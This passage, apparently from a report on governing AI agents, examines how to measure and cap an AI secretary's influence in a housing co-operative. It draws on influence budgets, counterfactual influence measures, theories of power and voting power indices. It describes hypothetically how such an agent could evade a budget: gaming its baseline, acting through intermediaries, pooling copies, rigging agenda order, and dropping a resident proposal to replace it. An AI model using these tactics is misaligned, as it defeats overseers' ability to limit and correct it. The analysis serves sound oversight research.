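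If the co-operative ran a trial anyway, with 100 residents in each group, it would have about one chance in four of detecting the 6-point effect. If 16 signed in one group and 10 in the other, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from 3 points below zero to 15 above, or from 7 fewer contracts to 31 more across the whole building. Residents also talk to one another, so the letter's arguments could reach the other group. If that raised the other group's signing rate to 13 per cent, the trial would measure M as 0.03 and understate the secretary's influence by half.

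Like the software that budgets tokens, Chen's system deducts a cautious estimate in advance, and it allows an action only if the remaining budget covers that estimate. Otherwise it blocks the action, falls back on the safe default or asks a person. Chen proves that if the upper estimates all hold with a given probability, the true total stays within the budget with at least that probability. With a budget of 30 contracts, the co-operative would refuse a letter with an upper estimate of 31, even though its most likely effect is 12. Most of that estimate comes from the co-operative's uncertainty about the letter's effect.

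The proof also depends on the upper estimates remaining valid while the agent reacts to them, and Chen warns that standard statistical methods don't guarantee this. These methods assume that new letters resemble the ones used to calibrate the estimates, but an agent that chooses letters partly by price will tend to pick those whose influence the co-operative has underestimated.

### Measuring the effect in a simulation

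In a simulation, a programmer can replay the same moment with and without an agent's action. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this to calculate one agent's influence on another at every step of a game. They replaced agent k's action with others it might have taken and recorded how the probabilities of agent j's next moves changed.

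Their baseline is j's average behaviour over all of k's possible actions, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. Influence is the distance between this average and j's behaviour after k's actual action, summed over all the other agents. They measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. They found that other measures worked about as well.

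The experiments rewarded agents for influencing other agents. The agents played two games about gathering apples, in which each agent gains in the short term by being selfish but everyone does better if they cooperate. Groups with the influence reward earned significantly more in total than groups of standard agents. In one game, an agent trained this way moved only when it was chasing an apple, so another player could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside that player's own field of view. When the researchers gave agents a channel for messages, the agents that were influenced most also tended to earn more individual reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other.

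A charge for influence would have discouraged the most useful signals in Jaques and colleagues' game, which is a reason to be cautious about such charges. But the result depends on the setting. The listeners could ignore messages, and they met the same speakers repeatedly, so a speaker that lied would have lost influence. Jaques and colleagues say that this may not hold in one-off encounters. The influence score also doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes it as rewarding an agent for its effect on others whether or not anybody benefits.

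The baseline in these experiments would also work badly for a budget. If the secretary sends the heating letter half the time, a resident's average chance of signing is 0.13, and a letter raises it 0.03 above that average. If the secretary sends the letter 99 times in 100, the average is 0.1594 and a letter raises it by only 0.0006. The secretary could therefore reduce the charge for each letter to almost nothing by sending the letter nearly every time. An agent's own habits can't serve as the baseline for a charge, though they work well as the baseline for a reward.

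In the first experiments, the researchers could read the other agents' probabilities directly. They later gave each agent a model that predicted the others' moves from its own observations, and the influence reward still worked. An inaccurate model gives noisy estimates, so they counted influence only on agents within view, where predictions were better. The co-operative could build a similar model of its residents from years of correspondence and votes, but the predictions would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points to tell 0.16 from 0.10. A model that accurate could also be used to find the letter most likely to make each resident sign, so the co-operative would have to deny the secretary access to it.

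### Effects passed on through others

The secretary can influence the residents without writing to them. It can persuade the committee's chair that the heating offer is good, and she can recommend it at the assembly. A charge that counts only people the agent contacts directly would record only the chair as influenced.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to measure how much of an action's effect passes through particular other people or agents. Its main example is a simulated hospital where an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override the recommendations. Changing one recommendation might save the patient either because the new treatment is better or because the change prompts the clinician to step in.

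Comparing three versions of events separates the effect that comes through the clinician from the AI system's other effects. In the first, the system makes the alternative recommendation. In the second, it makes the recommendation it actually made. The third keeps the actual recommendation, but the clinician acts as she would have after the alternative. Any improvement in the third version over the second must come from the change in the clinician's actions.

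In the co-operative, this would mean asking how many residents would sign if the secretary had persuaded nobody but the chair still spoke as if it had persuaded her. If 7 extra people would sign, the effect that passes through the chair is 7 signatures.

In the simulated hospital, these indirect effects were often large. The researchers took cases where treatment had failed and looked for single actions that would very probably have changed the result. Even when the clinician trusted the AI system a good deal, close to 40 per cent of its actions of this kind had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone.

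A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the effect of a single action into two parts. In one simulated case, treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI system at step 10. The paper attributes 45.6 per cent of the override's effect to what the clinician and the AI system would have done differently afterwards, and 54.4 per cent to the change in the patient's condition. Because the two parts interact, measuring each with the other held at what really happened doesn't always give the right total. The paper therefore defines the second part as the effect that would be lost if the clinician and the AI system reacted to the override but the patient's condition didn't change.

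All this requires a model of how each event causes the next, and data alone can't supply it. Several models can fit the same records perfectly, even when some of the records come from experiments, and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming that the possible outcomes have an order, and that a higher value of the random factor never leads to a lower outcome. When they tested their method with the wrong order, its estimates could be far off. Researchers can check the assumption in a simulator, but the co-operative has no way of checking it for the chair.

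Even with a perfect model, the co-operative would have to decide whom to charge. If the chair also used an AI agent with its own budget, charging both it and the secretary for the same 7 contracts would count them twice. Charging only the agent that spoke to the residents would give the secretary a reason to work through others. Leaving the chair's agent out would let it pass on any advice without using its budget. Some of the contracts may also spread from neighbour to neighbour, which is a question for models of how influence spreads.

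### Two agents, one piece of advice

Suppose the resident in flat 14 asks two AI agents, the co-operative's secretary and her bank's assistant, about the heating offer. Both recommend signing, and either recommendation alone would have been enough. She would still have signed without the secretary's advice, so the secretary's M is 1 − 1 = 0, and the same is true of the bank's assistant. If neither had advised her, she would not have signed, so their M together is 1. Neither agent uses any of its budget, although together they caused her to sign.

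The budgets also miss most of the effect in less extreme cases. Suppose either agent's letter alone raises a resident's chance of signing from 0.10 to 0.16, and both together raise it to 0.17. Given that the other agent writes, each letter adds 0.01, or 2 contracts among 200 residents. The two budgets therefore record 4 contracts in total, but the letters together add 14. The budgets can also overcount. If a resident signs only when two advisers agree, removing either one changes her decision, so each has an M of 1 and the budgets record two changed decisions instead of one.

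When two agents would influence a decision in the same way, the stepwise baseline charges whichever writes first, provided it counts only immediate effects. If the secretary writes on Monday and the resident makes up her mind, the secretary is charged for the whole decision. Correcting the baseline for delayed effects, which lets it catch slow damage, removes this charge. The corrected baseline compares later events with what would have happened without Monday's letter, and the bank's assistant would have written on Tuesday. The bank's assistant isn't charged either, because by Tuesday the resident has already decided.

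The usual reply is to share the credit by averaging over the orders in which the agents could have arrived, using a formula from the theory of voting power. If the secretary comes first, it is credited with the whole change and the bank's assistant with none, and the reverse holds if the bank's assistant comes first, so each is charged half. In the case with probabilities, each is charged the average of 0.06 and 0.01, which is 0.035, or 7 contracts, and the two charges add up to 14. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the same formula in their follow-up to divide the effect that passes through several agents. They show that it is the only method that meets a set of conditions they consider reasonable, including that the shares add up to the whole.

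Averaging needs far more information. For two agents, the co-operative must know what residents would do with neither letter, with each letter alone, and with both. Ten agents give 1,024 combinations, almost none of which will occur, and a trial would need a separate group of residents for each. A simulation can replace the trial only if its model of the residents is accurate for combinations that nobody has observed.

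It also makes the charge hard to know in advance. The charge for the secretary's letter is 12 contracts if the bank's assistant stays silent and 7 if it writes too, so the co-operative can't set the charge until it knows what other companies' agents will do.

Sharing the charge also lets copies of an agent influence more decisions within their budgets. If ten agents give the resident in flat 14 the same advice, and any one of them would have been enough to settle the decision, each is charged a tenth of a decision. If each has its own budget, the group can settle ten times as many decisions as one agent could before any of them runs out. Chen deals with similar tricks by adding up everything under common control, so that one owner's agents share one budget. That works for copies that belong to one company, but not for agents from ten companies that give the same advice because they all run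 on the same language model.

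## Influence through agendas, expectations and beliefs

A budget based on M counts the decisions that an agent changes. From the early 1960s, critics of Dahl argued that much power never shows up as a changed decision. Someone who chooses which questions come to a vote can get the result she wants without changing anyone's mind. Others get their way because people expect trouble from crossing them, or because they have shaped what people want. The co-operative's secretary drafts the agendas, carries the committee's messages and writes most of what residents read about the building, so it could do all of these things.

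### Choosing the order of the votes

Suppose three committee members, Ruth, Tom and Ines, have to choose a roofing contractor from X, Y and Z. They agree to vote between two of the firms, then between the winner and the third. The secretary passes on their messages, so it knows how each of them ranks the firms, and it decides which two go first.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
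|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | X | Y | Z |
| Tom | Y | Z | X |
| Ines | Z | X | Y |

Ruth and Ines prefer X to Y, Ruth and Tom prefer Y to Z, and Tom and Ines prefer Z to X. Each firm beats one rival and loses to the other by two votes to one, so the order of the votes decides which firm gets the job. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Firm that gets the job |
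|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | X against Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | Y against X | X |
| Z against X | Z | Z against Y | Y |

If all three members vote for the firm they prefer each time, the firm left out of the first vote always wins. If the secretary wants Z, it puts X against Y first.

If the co-operative penalises the secretary for changes in how each member votes between two firms, the penalty is zero, because Ines prefers Z to X whatever the order. The secretary is penalised only if the listed response is the committee's choice. If the members would otherwise have drawn the order by lot, Z would have had a 1 in 3 chance of winning, so the secretary's M for that choice is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If they would have used alphabetical order, starting with X against Y, Z would have won anyway and M is 0.

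Members who look ahead can upset the plan. Ruth likes Z least. If she sees that X will lose to Z in the second vote, she can vote for Y in the first, and Y then beats Z. But a secretary that expects all three members to look ahead can put Y against Z first. Tom then sees that Y would lose to X, his last choice, in the second vote, so he votes for Z, which goes on to beat X.

Such circles are unusual. If each member were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a circle would arise in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 1 in 18. In all the others, one firm beats both rivals and wins whatever the order of the votes. The secretary could still defeat that firm by never forwarding its quotation, so controlling the list is more useful than controlling the order.

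The co-operative can measure control of the order almost perfectly. Before anyone sets the order, the members could send their rankings to a short program that works out the winner under all three possible orders. With five firms, there would be 60 orders to check. If the winner is always the same, the order gives the secretary no power over sincere voters. If it varies, the members can draw lots for the order, so that the secretary has no say in it.

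An agenda can also combine questions. *Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2023) retells a case that Riker made famous, in which Senator Chauncey Depew slowed a constitutional amendment for the popular election of senators by bundling it with federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. Carpenter points out that if Depew was sincere, he was adding race to the matters under discussion, and that if he was scheming, as Riker thought, he was taking away a simple vote that much of the public would have wanted. The record of the proposal is the same either way, and M doesn't depend on intent, so a co-operative could count the bundling of the loan with an unpopular rise in fees against its secretary without first deciding why the secretary did it.

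### Keeping a question off the list

Dahl's study of New Haven judged people influential if they successfully proposed measures in urban redevelopment, public education or party nominations. In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses anyone who can stop a proposal from being considered. According to Baldwin, their article became the most cited that the *American Political Science Review* published between 1945 and 2005, and it was probably the first to call a form of power a "face".

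Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, use the term "nondecision-making" for limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Suppose residents send in twelve requests for the next assembly, and the AI secretary leaves one off the draft agenda, a proposal to replace it with a person. The assembly votes on the other eleven exactly as it would have done anyway.

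The co-operative can detect this omission by comparing the requests that came in with the agenda that went out. But every agenda omits countless topics, so the co-operative also needs a rule for which omissions count as exercises of power. Lukes and Haglund (2005) argue in *Power and Luck* that failing to act can be an exercise of power, and that identifying such failures requires a baseline expectation that the agent could have acted and could be held responsible for not doing so. Their example is the United States under George W. Bush declining to ratify the Kyoto protocol on climate change. In the co-operative, a rule that any request with ten signatures goes on the agenda would provide this expectation.

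Setting a penalty for the omission is harder than detecting it. If the assembly would have replaced the secretary with probability 0.3, leaving the item out lowered that proposal's chance of passing from 0.3 to zero, but nobody voted, so the 0.3 is a guess. The co-operative would do better to have a person or a simple program add every qualifying request to the agenda, so that the secretary has no discretion to penalise.

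Comparing requests with agendas can't reveal requests that nobody wrote. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate nondecisions that someone brings about by covert control from those that come from a general bias in the community. A meter needs that distinction, because the co-operative can count a dropped request against its secretary, but not habits that predate the secretary. If residents have never thought of the secretary's job as open to question, nobody will ask about it. Carpenter gives a graver example. Before the petitions against slavery in Britain and the United States, much debate rested on the assumption that legislatures could not or should not deal with the matter. He recommends judging such campaigns by whether they shifted the agenda in the long run, not only by the laws that followed. A meter that checks one assembly at a time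 would miss an agent that narrows the agenda gradually.

### Complying in advance

People also adjust to what they think someone will do. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in 1937. Bachrach and Baratz use it to explain why a President who sends Congress only bills it will like has no power over Congress, even if they all pass.

In the co-operative, the residents may be the ones who adjust. Suppose the secretary schedules repairs and has recommended the loan, and some residents suspect that its critics wait longer for a plumber. Forty residents would send the committee an objection if they thought the secretary had no view on the loan, but only 25 do. The secretary has threatened nobody, and it may treat every repair alike. Bachrach and Baratz call this a misanticipated reaction, in which someone grudgingly conforms and later finds that he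 misread the other's wishes, or that no punishment was coming. Lukes and Haglund recall Václav Havel's greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia, who puts a sign saying "Workers of the World, Unite!" among his onions and carrots because he wants to be left in peace, though he doesn't expect anyone to read it.

In Dahl's 1957 definition, A must act before B responds, so a secretary that has done nothing has no M for the missing objections. In 1976, after his student Jack Nagel published a book on power, Dahl revised the definition so that A's preferences can be what changes B's behaviour. Baldwin regards this as Dahl's only fundamental revision. Under the revised definition, the co-operative can compare the 40 objections with the 25 and count the 15 missing ones against the secretary.

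A budget probably should not include this charge. A budget works by blocking the next action, and here there is no action to block. The charge also depends on what residents believe about the secretary, so a false rumour about plumbers could use up the secretary's budget.

The secretary's log would not record the missing objections, but the co-operative could look for them with a trial. It could give a randomly chosen half of the residents a letterbox that the secretary can't read, and compare how many people object in each group. By the formula used for the heating letter, it would need about 375 people in each group to detect a difference between 20 per cent and 12.5 per cent objecting. With 100 in each group, it would have to pool the results of about four motions, and more in practice, because the same residents would take part each time.

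Interviews might help explain the silence. Bachrach and Baratz argue that their approach does not require mind-reading, because researchers can infer intent from detailed observation of behaviour, as courts do. But a resident who is afraid to object may also be afraid to explain why, and she then looks the same as one who is content. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, whom Carpenter quotes, warned that repression "may assume the guise of a false unanimity".

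### Shaping what people want

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes added a third face of power, in which A affects what B wants or thinks, so that B never comes into open conflict with A. Lukes and Haglund write that people may stop wanting what they believe they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes are sour, or that censors may deceive them. Lukes and Haglund also cite the writer Thomas Frank on Kansas, where Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax as help for small farmers, although farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed.

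Some of this influence can be measured. M can describe a change of belief as well as a change of vote, and trials of AI persuasion estimate such changes. The co-operative could send half its residents a newsletter about borrowing written by the secretary and the other half one written by a person, then ask both groups how risky they think the loan is. This would estimate the average effect of one newsletter, though with only 200 residents the estimate would be imprecise.

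After the secretary has written every notice for ten years, this comparison is no longer possible, because every resident has read them. A survey from before the secretary arrived would help a little, but changing interest rates, new neighbours and leaking roofs would also have affected opinions over those ten years. The log would hold about a thousand letters, each perhaps harmless by itself.

Even a complete history might not show what people would otherwise have wanted. Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with poisonous air. Baldwin objects that Lukes assumed there was no trade-off between clean air and jobs, which is the point in dispute. The workers may have weighed such a trade-off and chosen the jobs, but if there was none, power is a plausible explanation for their silence.

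Lukes and Haglund accept that judging the extent of power requires value judgements, since more power means bringing about more significant outcomes. They also think power is most effective when it is hardest to observe. If they are right, measures of power will be least reliable for the AI agents whose power it is most important to measure.

### Baldwin and Lukes on Dahl's definition

Baldwin denies that any of this requires a new concept of power. In *Power and International Relations*, he takes the "behaviour" that A changes to include beliefs, preferences, expectations and emotions, and he notes that Lukes himself described the three faces as interpretations of one underlying concept. *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* adds that power in Dahl's sense can be invisible, indirect and slow. On this view, the definition covers the roofing vote. The response is the committee's choice, and M is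 2/3 if the alternative was a draw by lot.

Lukes conceded in 2015 that the 1957 definition covers all three faces of power, but said it was too broad to be the concept that drove the research in New Haven. He argued that a concept of power should provide "a guide to questions and an orientation for research". Baldwin thinks this asks too much of a concept, because researchers can get their questions from curiosity, fear or existing theories. He prefers sparse definitions, since whatever goes into a definition becomes true by definition. In 1974 Lukes required power to harm the interests of the person subject to it, but in 2005 he called this requirement a mistake, citing seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples.

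Baldwin has the stronger argument about the concept. He reports that Dahl once showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence, and finds it ironic that people call Dahl's view one-dimensional. But having so many types is a reason to side with Lukes when designing a meter. The co-operative can't watch for all of them, so it has to choose, and Dahl's definition gives it no reason to list the committee's choice as well as the members' votes. If it had listed only the votes, the secretary could have picked the roofer without the meter recording any influence.

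### Luck, and power that nobody uses

An agent may also get what it wants without having any power. The political philosopher Brian Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Suppose the secretary favours the loan, which passes with probability 0.7 if the secretary stays silent and 0.8 if it writes to residents. The secretary's luck is 0.7, and its decisiveness, which is also its M, is 0.1.

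Barry distinguished power from decisiveness, because decisiveness depends on what other people happen to want. He held that an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

The political scientist Keith Dowding extended the idea to "systematic luck". He argued that capitalists often get what they want from governments without acting, because of how society is structured. He also warned against the "blame fallacy", the belief that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them.

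Lukes and Haglund agree that power has to be shown and not assumed, but they think luck explains very little of capitalists' influence over politicians. Capitalists constrain politicians by making ordinary investment decisions, and the comparison with Scandinavia suggests that political choices determine how much power capitalists have. Dowding accepted that politicians may hold back because they fear business would intervene, which is an anticipated reaction.

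The same confusion could affect the secretary's account. Suppose the loan would pass with probability only 0.5 if residents thought the secretary had no view. The secretary's silence then adds 0.2, because some opponents keep quiet, but under Barry's definitions the whole 0.7 is luck. A long run of results that suit the secretary may be luck, so it doesn't justify a charge, but it does justify checking how objections reach the committee.

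The philosopher Peter Morriss coined the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of treating power as if it existed only when used. In *On the Concept of Power*, Parietti (2015) presents the complaint about agendas as an early version of this criticism, since an actor in a dominant position may not need to do anything. He argues that power is a kind of possibility, and that power over people is one case of the power to do something. M largely avoids this criticism, because an act can have an M even if A never performs it. The criticism does apply to a budget, which deducts only for actions. A secretary with wide discretion over agendas could keep its budget full for years and then decide the only important vote.

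Where influence leaves no usable record, the co-operative would therefore have to limit what the secretary can do. It could draw the order of votes by lot, let objections bypass the secretary, and have residents write some of the newsletters. Each of these measures would also reduce the help residents get from the secretary.

The ability to cast proxies is the easiest to limit, because its effect follows from the voting rule. Suppose the other 170 residents all vote. Without the secretary's proxies, the loan needs 86 of their votes to pass. If the secretary casts 30 proxies in favour, the loan needs only 71, so the secretary is decisive when 71 to 85 of the others support it. With 10 proxies, the secretary is decisive only when 81 to 85 do. The co-operative can calculate both ranges without knowing how any resident will vote.

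## Voting power indices: how often one voter decides

A voting power index measures how often a voter would be pivotal under a given rule, meaning that the voter's choice would change the result, given what the others do. The co-operative can work out in advance which divisions of the other residents would let its secretary settle a vote. To calculate the secretary's index, it must also judge how likely each division is.

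Two indices dominate the subject. Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed one in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. They meant it for people who redesign legislatures, because the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias that nobody intended. The geneticist Lionel Penrose had published the other in 1946, but researchers forgot it until the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. There are now dozens more. In *Voting Power*, a survey of the field, Napel (2017) compares the indices to maps of the same place, each stressing some features at the expense of others.

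### Winning coalitions

Both indices start from a list of voters and a rule that determines which groups can settle a decision together. These groups are called winning coalitions. A winning coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from winning.

In Napel's first example, three people hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes, and a proposal needs a simple majority. Any two of them can pass it and nobody can pass it alone, so the minimal winning coalitions are the three pairs. Each voter needs one ally, whatever their share, so all three have equal power. If a company gave an AI agent 15 per cent of the votes in such a body to keep its power small, the agent would still hold a third of the power.

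A voter can also have votes but no power to change the result. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, describe four voters with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, where a majority is 15 of the 29. Any two of the first three voters reach it, and the voter with 2 votes never makes a difference.

Some decision rules don't assign weights to voters. Napel mentions laws that need the approval of two chambers and a president. The co-operative could have such a rule without noticing. Suppose its committee of seven approves payments by majority, but the payment software sends nothing until the secretary confirms the details. If the secretary can refuse, a winning coalition consists of the secretary and at least four committee members. The secretary should then be counted as a voter, although the co-operative never gave it a vote.

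### Orders of arrival and combinations of votes

Suppose Ruth holds 50 votes in a small company, Tom holds 49 and an AI secretary holds 1, and a motion needs 51. The winning coalitions are Ruth and Tom, Ruth and the secretary, and all three.

In the Shapley–Shubik index, voters join the supporters of a motion one at a time, and the voter who first brings the total to at least 51 is pivotal. Three voters can join in six possible orders.

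| Order of arrival | Running total of votes | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Tom, secretary | 50, 99, 100 | Tom |
| Ruth, secretary, Tom | 50, 51, 100 | Secretary |
| Tom, Ruth, secretary | 49, 99, 100 | Ruth |
| Tom, secretary, Ruth | 49, 50, 100 | Ruth |
| Secretary, Ruth, Tom | 1, 51, 100 | Ruth |
| Secretary, Tom, Ruth | 1, 50, 100 | Ruth |

If the six orders are equally likely, Ruth decides the vote with probability 4/6, or 2/3. Tom and the secretary each decide it with probability 1/6, even though Tom has 49 votes and the secretary has one.

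Writing out every order soon becomes impractical, so the general formula groups them. Take a coalition S of s voters that loses without voter i and wins with i. Its members can arrive in s! orders before i, where s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1, and the remaining voters can arrive in (n − s − 1)! orders after i. There are n! orders in all, so

Shapley–Shubik index of i = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! / n!,

where the sum runs over all such coalitions S. Ruth turns three coalitions from losing to winning: Tom alone, the secretary alone, and the two together. They contribute 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6, which add up to 2/3 again.

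The order in which voters join matters if they bargain. Napel explains that the keenest supporters would presumably join first, so the pivotal voter is the least enthusiastic one whose support the motion needs. The others may have to change the motion to win that voter over.

The Penrose–Banzhaf index ignores the order and treats every combination of the other voters as equally likely. With n voters there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such combinations, so

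Banzhaf index of i = (number of coalitions that i turns from losing to winning) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

Ruth decides the outcome in three of the four combinations of votes by Tom and the secretary, so her index is 3/4. Tom decides it only when Ruth votes in favour and the secretary doesn't, which is one combination in four, so his index is 1/4. The secretary's is also 1/4. The three indices add up to 5/4, and some researchers divide each by this total to get shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Napel advises care with this normalised version because the shares can no longer be read as probabilities. The secretary would decide a quarter of the votes, so a cap should use 1/4 rather than 1/5.

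Under the payments rule, a confirmation step meant to catch wrong account numbers would make the secretary the most powerful participant in every payment by either index. The secretary is pivotal if at least four of the seven members approve, which happens in half of all combinations, so its Banzhaf index is 1/2. In a random order of arrival, it is pivotal if it comes fifth or later out of eight, so its Shapley–Shubik index is also 1/2. Each committee member has a Banzhaf index of only 5/32 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/14.

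### The Banzhaf index as a difference in probabilities

Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx define a voter's power in a form that Dahl would have recognised:

power of i = Pr(motion passes if i votes yes) − Pr(motion passes if i votes no).

If everyone else votes by tossing a coin, this equals the Banzhaf index. When the secretary votes yes, its motion passes if Ruth also votes yes, which has probability 1/2. When it votes no, the motion passes only if Ruth and Tom both vote yes, which has probability 1/4. The difference is 1/4. For Ruth, the two probabilities are 3/4 and 0.

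This is Dahl's M*, the measure he proposed for senators, with two improvements. The probabilities come from the voting rule and an assumption about how the others vote, so nobody has to estimate them from past roll calls. The formula also holds everyone else's vote constant. Gelman and colleagues stress that it measures the direct effect of changing a vote and leaves out whatever the vote reveals about the other voters. The chameleon, who always guessed the majority, scored 1 on the roll calls but scores no more on the Banzhaf index than any other senator with one vote.

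This formula compares voting for a proposal with voting against it, whereas Dahl's M compares acting with doing nothing. Suppose the secretary holds 30 proxies and the 170 other voters each decide by tossing a coin. Voting for the loan instead of staying away changes the result when 71 to 85 of the others support it, which has a probability of 0.52. Voting for it instead of against it changes the result when 71 to 100 of them support it, which has a probability of 0.98. The co-operative should use the second figure to limit power, because a secretary with 30 proxies can vote either way.

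Under the coin-toss assumption, a voter ends up on the winning side with probability 1/2 plus half of her Banzhaf index. A voter with no power still gets her way half the time, which Barry would put down to luck. The secretary with one vote out of 100 gets its way 62.5 per cent of the time, and 12.5 points of that come from power.

### Ten proxies or thirty

The two indices can give very different values for the same holding. Suppose all 200 votes in the co-operative's assembly are cast, the secretary votes its proxies as a block, and every other resident has one vote.

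| Proxies held by the secretary | Share of the votes | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.026 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.052 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 15% | 0.175 | 0.98 |

A limit of 0.2 on the Shapley–Shubik index would let an agent hold all 30 proxies, while the same limit on the Banzhaf index would not let it hold five.

The gap comes from different assumptions about how the other residents vote. If all 170 vote by coin toss, the number in favour will be between 72 and 98 about 95 times in 100, so a block of 30 votes almost always decides the result. The Shapley–Shubik index, as Napel explains in a note, is equivalent to assuming that all voters share the same probability of voting yes, and that this probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Support among the 170 is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 170,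 and the secretary decides the result in only 30 of those 171 cases.

The co-operative may also know something about the motion. The table below gives the chance that 30 proxies would decide it under several assumptions. In the last three rows, the residents' shared probability of voting yes varies around a forecast, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Assumption about the other 170 residents | Chance that the secretary decides |
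|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 0.98 |
| Any level of support is equally likely | 0.175 |
| Forecast of 50% in favour | 0.84 |
| Forecast of 60% in favour | 0.44 |
| Forecast of 80% in favour | less than 0.001 |

The Banzhaf index assumes that each voter tosses a coin. Of the five assumptions, this one produces the closest votes and therefore the highest reading, so the index is the more cautious choice for a cap. A forecast of the vote would be more realistic, but the secretary's own letters could affect it, and it would need redoing for every motion.

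A large block of votes also reduces everyone else's power. If all 200 residents voted separately, each would have a Banzhaf index of about 0.056. When the secretary casts 30 proxy votes as a block, each remaining resident's index falls to about 0.004, a thirteenth of what it was.

Turnout is harder to deal with. The calculations assume that everyone on the list votes. If only 40 votes are cast and the secretary casts 10 of them, its Banzhaf index is 0.93 instead of 0.53. The co-operative can't know the turnout when it hands out the proxies, but when the assembly opens it can count the people present, calculate the index and tell the secretary how many proxies it may use.

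### Small committees and sudden jumps

When the co-operative caps a voter's power in a small body, it has only a few levels to choose from. With three voters, there are a handful of different rules, and a voter with any power under one of them has a Shapley–Shubik index of at least 1/6. If the roofing committee wanted to admit an AI agent as its third member with 10 per cent of the power, no choice of weights would achieve it, because the agent would have either no power or at least 16.7 per cent.

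Napel describes one way around this. Before each decision, the committee randomly picks the share of votes needed to pass a motion, anywhere from half to all. Each voter's normalised Banzhaf index then equals her share of the votes. In the example with Ruth and Tom, the secretary's index would fall from 1/5 to 1/100, in line with having one vote in 100. But some motions would need near-unanimity by chance, and Napel notes that such rules seem to play no role in practice.

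An agent's power can also jump without the agent doing anything. Suppose the agent has 1 vote and three other members have 2 votes each, with a simple majority required. Any two of the others hold 4 of the 7 votes, which is enough to win. The agent and one other member hold only 3, so the agent has no power. If another member with 2 votes joins, the majority rises to 5 of 9. Any three of the five voters can then reach it, and no two can. The agent's share of power rises from zero to a fifth, although its share of the votes falls from 14 to 11 per cent.

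Researchers call a gain of this kind the paradox of new members. In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) looked for it in a laboratory. Participants proposed and voted on ways to divide a budget, and the researchers measured voting power by each player's average payoff. A co-operative that caps an agent's index would have to recalculate the index whenever somebody joined or left the committee or gave away votes.

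Some indices have a worse defect for this purpose, because they can give a voter with more votes a lower score than one with fewer. The Holler–Packel index, for example, counts only minimal winning coalitions. Napel's example has five voters with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes and a quota of 51. The voter with 20 votes belongs to two minimal winning coalitions and scores 2/15, while each voter with 15 belongs to three and scores 3/15. An agent with 15 votes could therefore lower its score by swapping them for the 20-vote holding. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices don't allow this, because in weighted voting they never score a voter with more votes below one with fewer.

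### Calculating the index for a large body

The number of possible coalitions doubles with each additional voter. Kempinski and Kachman (2025) note in *InfluenceNet* that 20 agents have 1,048,576 possible coalitions. Checking them one by one would be infeasible for 200 residents.

There are two standard shortcuts. The first counts all coalitions with the same number of votes at once, and it works by multiplying out brackets. For the secretary with one vote, the brackets for Ruth and Tom are

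(1 + x⁵⁰)(1 + x⁴⁹) = 1 + x⁴⁹ + x⁵⁰ + x⁹⁹.

The exponents 0, 49, 50 and 99 are the vote totals that Ruth and Tom can produce. The secretary's single vote matters only when their total is 50, which is one case in four. The second shortcut is to draw coalitions at random and count how often the voter is pivotal. With 10,000 draws, the estimate of the Banzhaf index will usually be within one percentage point.

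Kempinski and Kachman used such samples to train neural networks that predict both indices for new groups. The networks' average errors were low, but networks trained on groups of one size did worse on groups of another. A co-operative doesn't need them, since its residents have one vote each and a spreadsheet can calculate the indices exactly. The networks might help someone who has to calculate power repeatedly for many overlapping groups of agents.

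In large bodies without large voters, a power index adds little to the vote counts. Napel reports that under certain conditions the ratio of two voters' power approaches the ratio of their votes as the body grows. Gelman and colleagues checked this for the Electoral College, which elects the American president. Its states had between 3 and 54 votes out of 538, and a simple proportional formula came within 10 per cent of each state's Banzhaf index. The conditions fail when one voter stays large while the others are small, as in the co-operative's assembly. The secretary there holds 30 proxies, which is 30 times a resident's vote, but has more than 200 times a resident's power.

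### Coalitions that will never form

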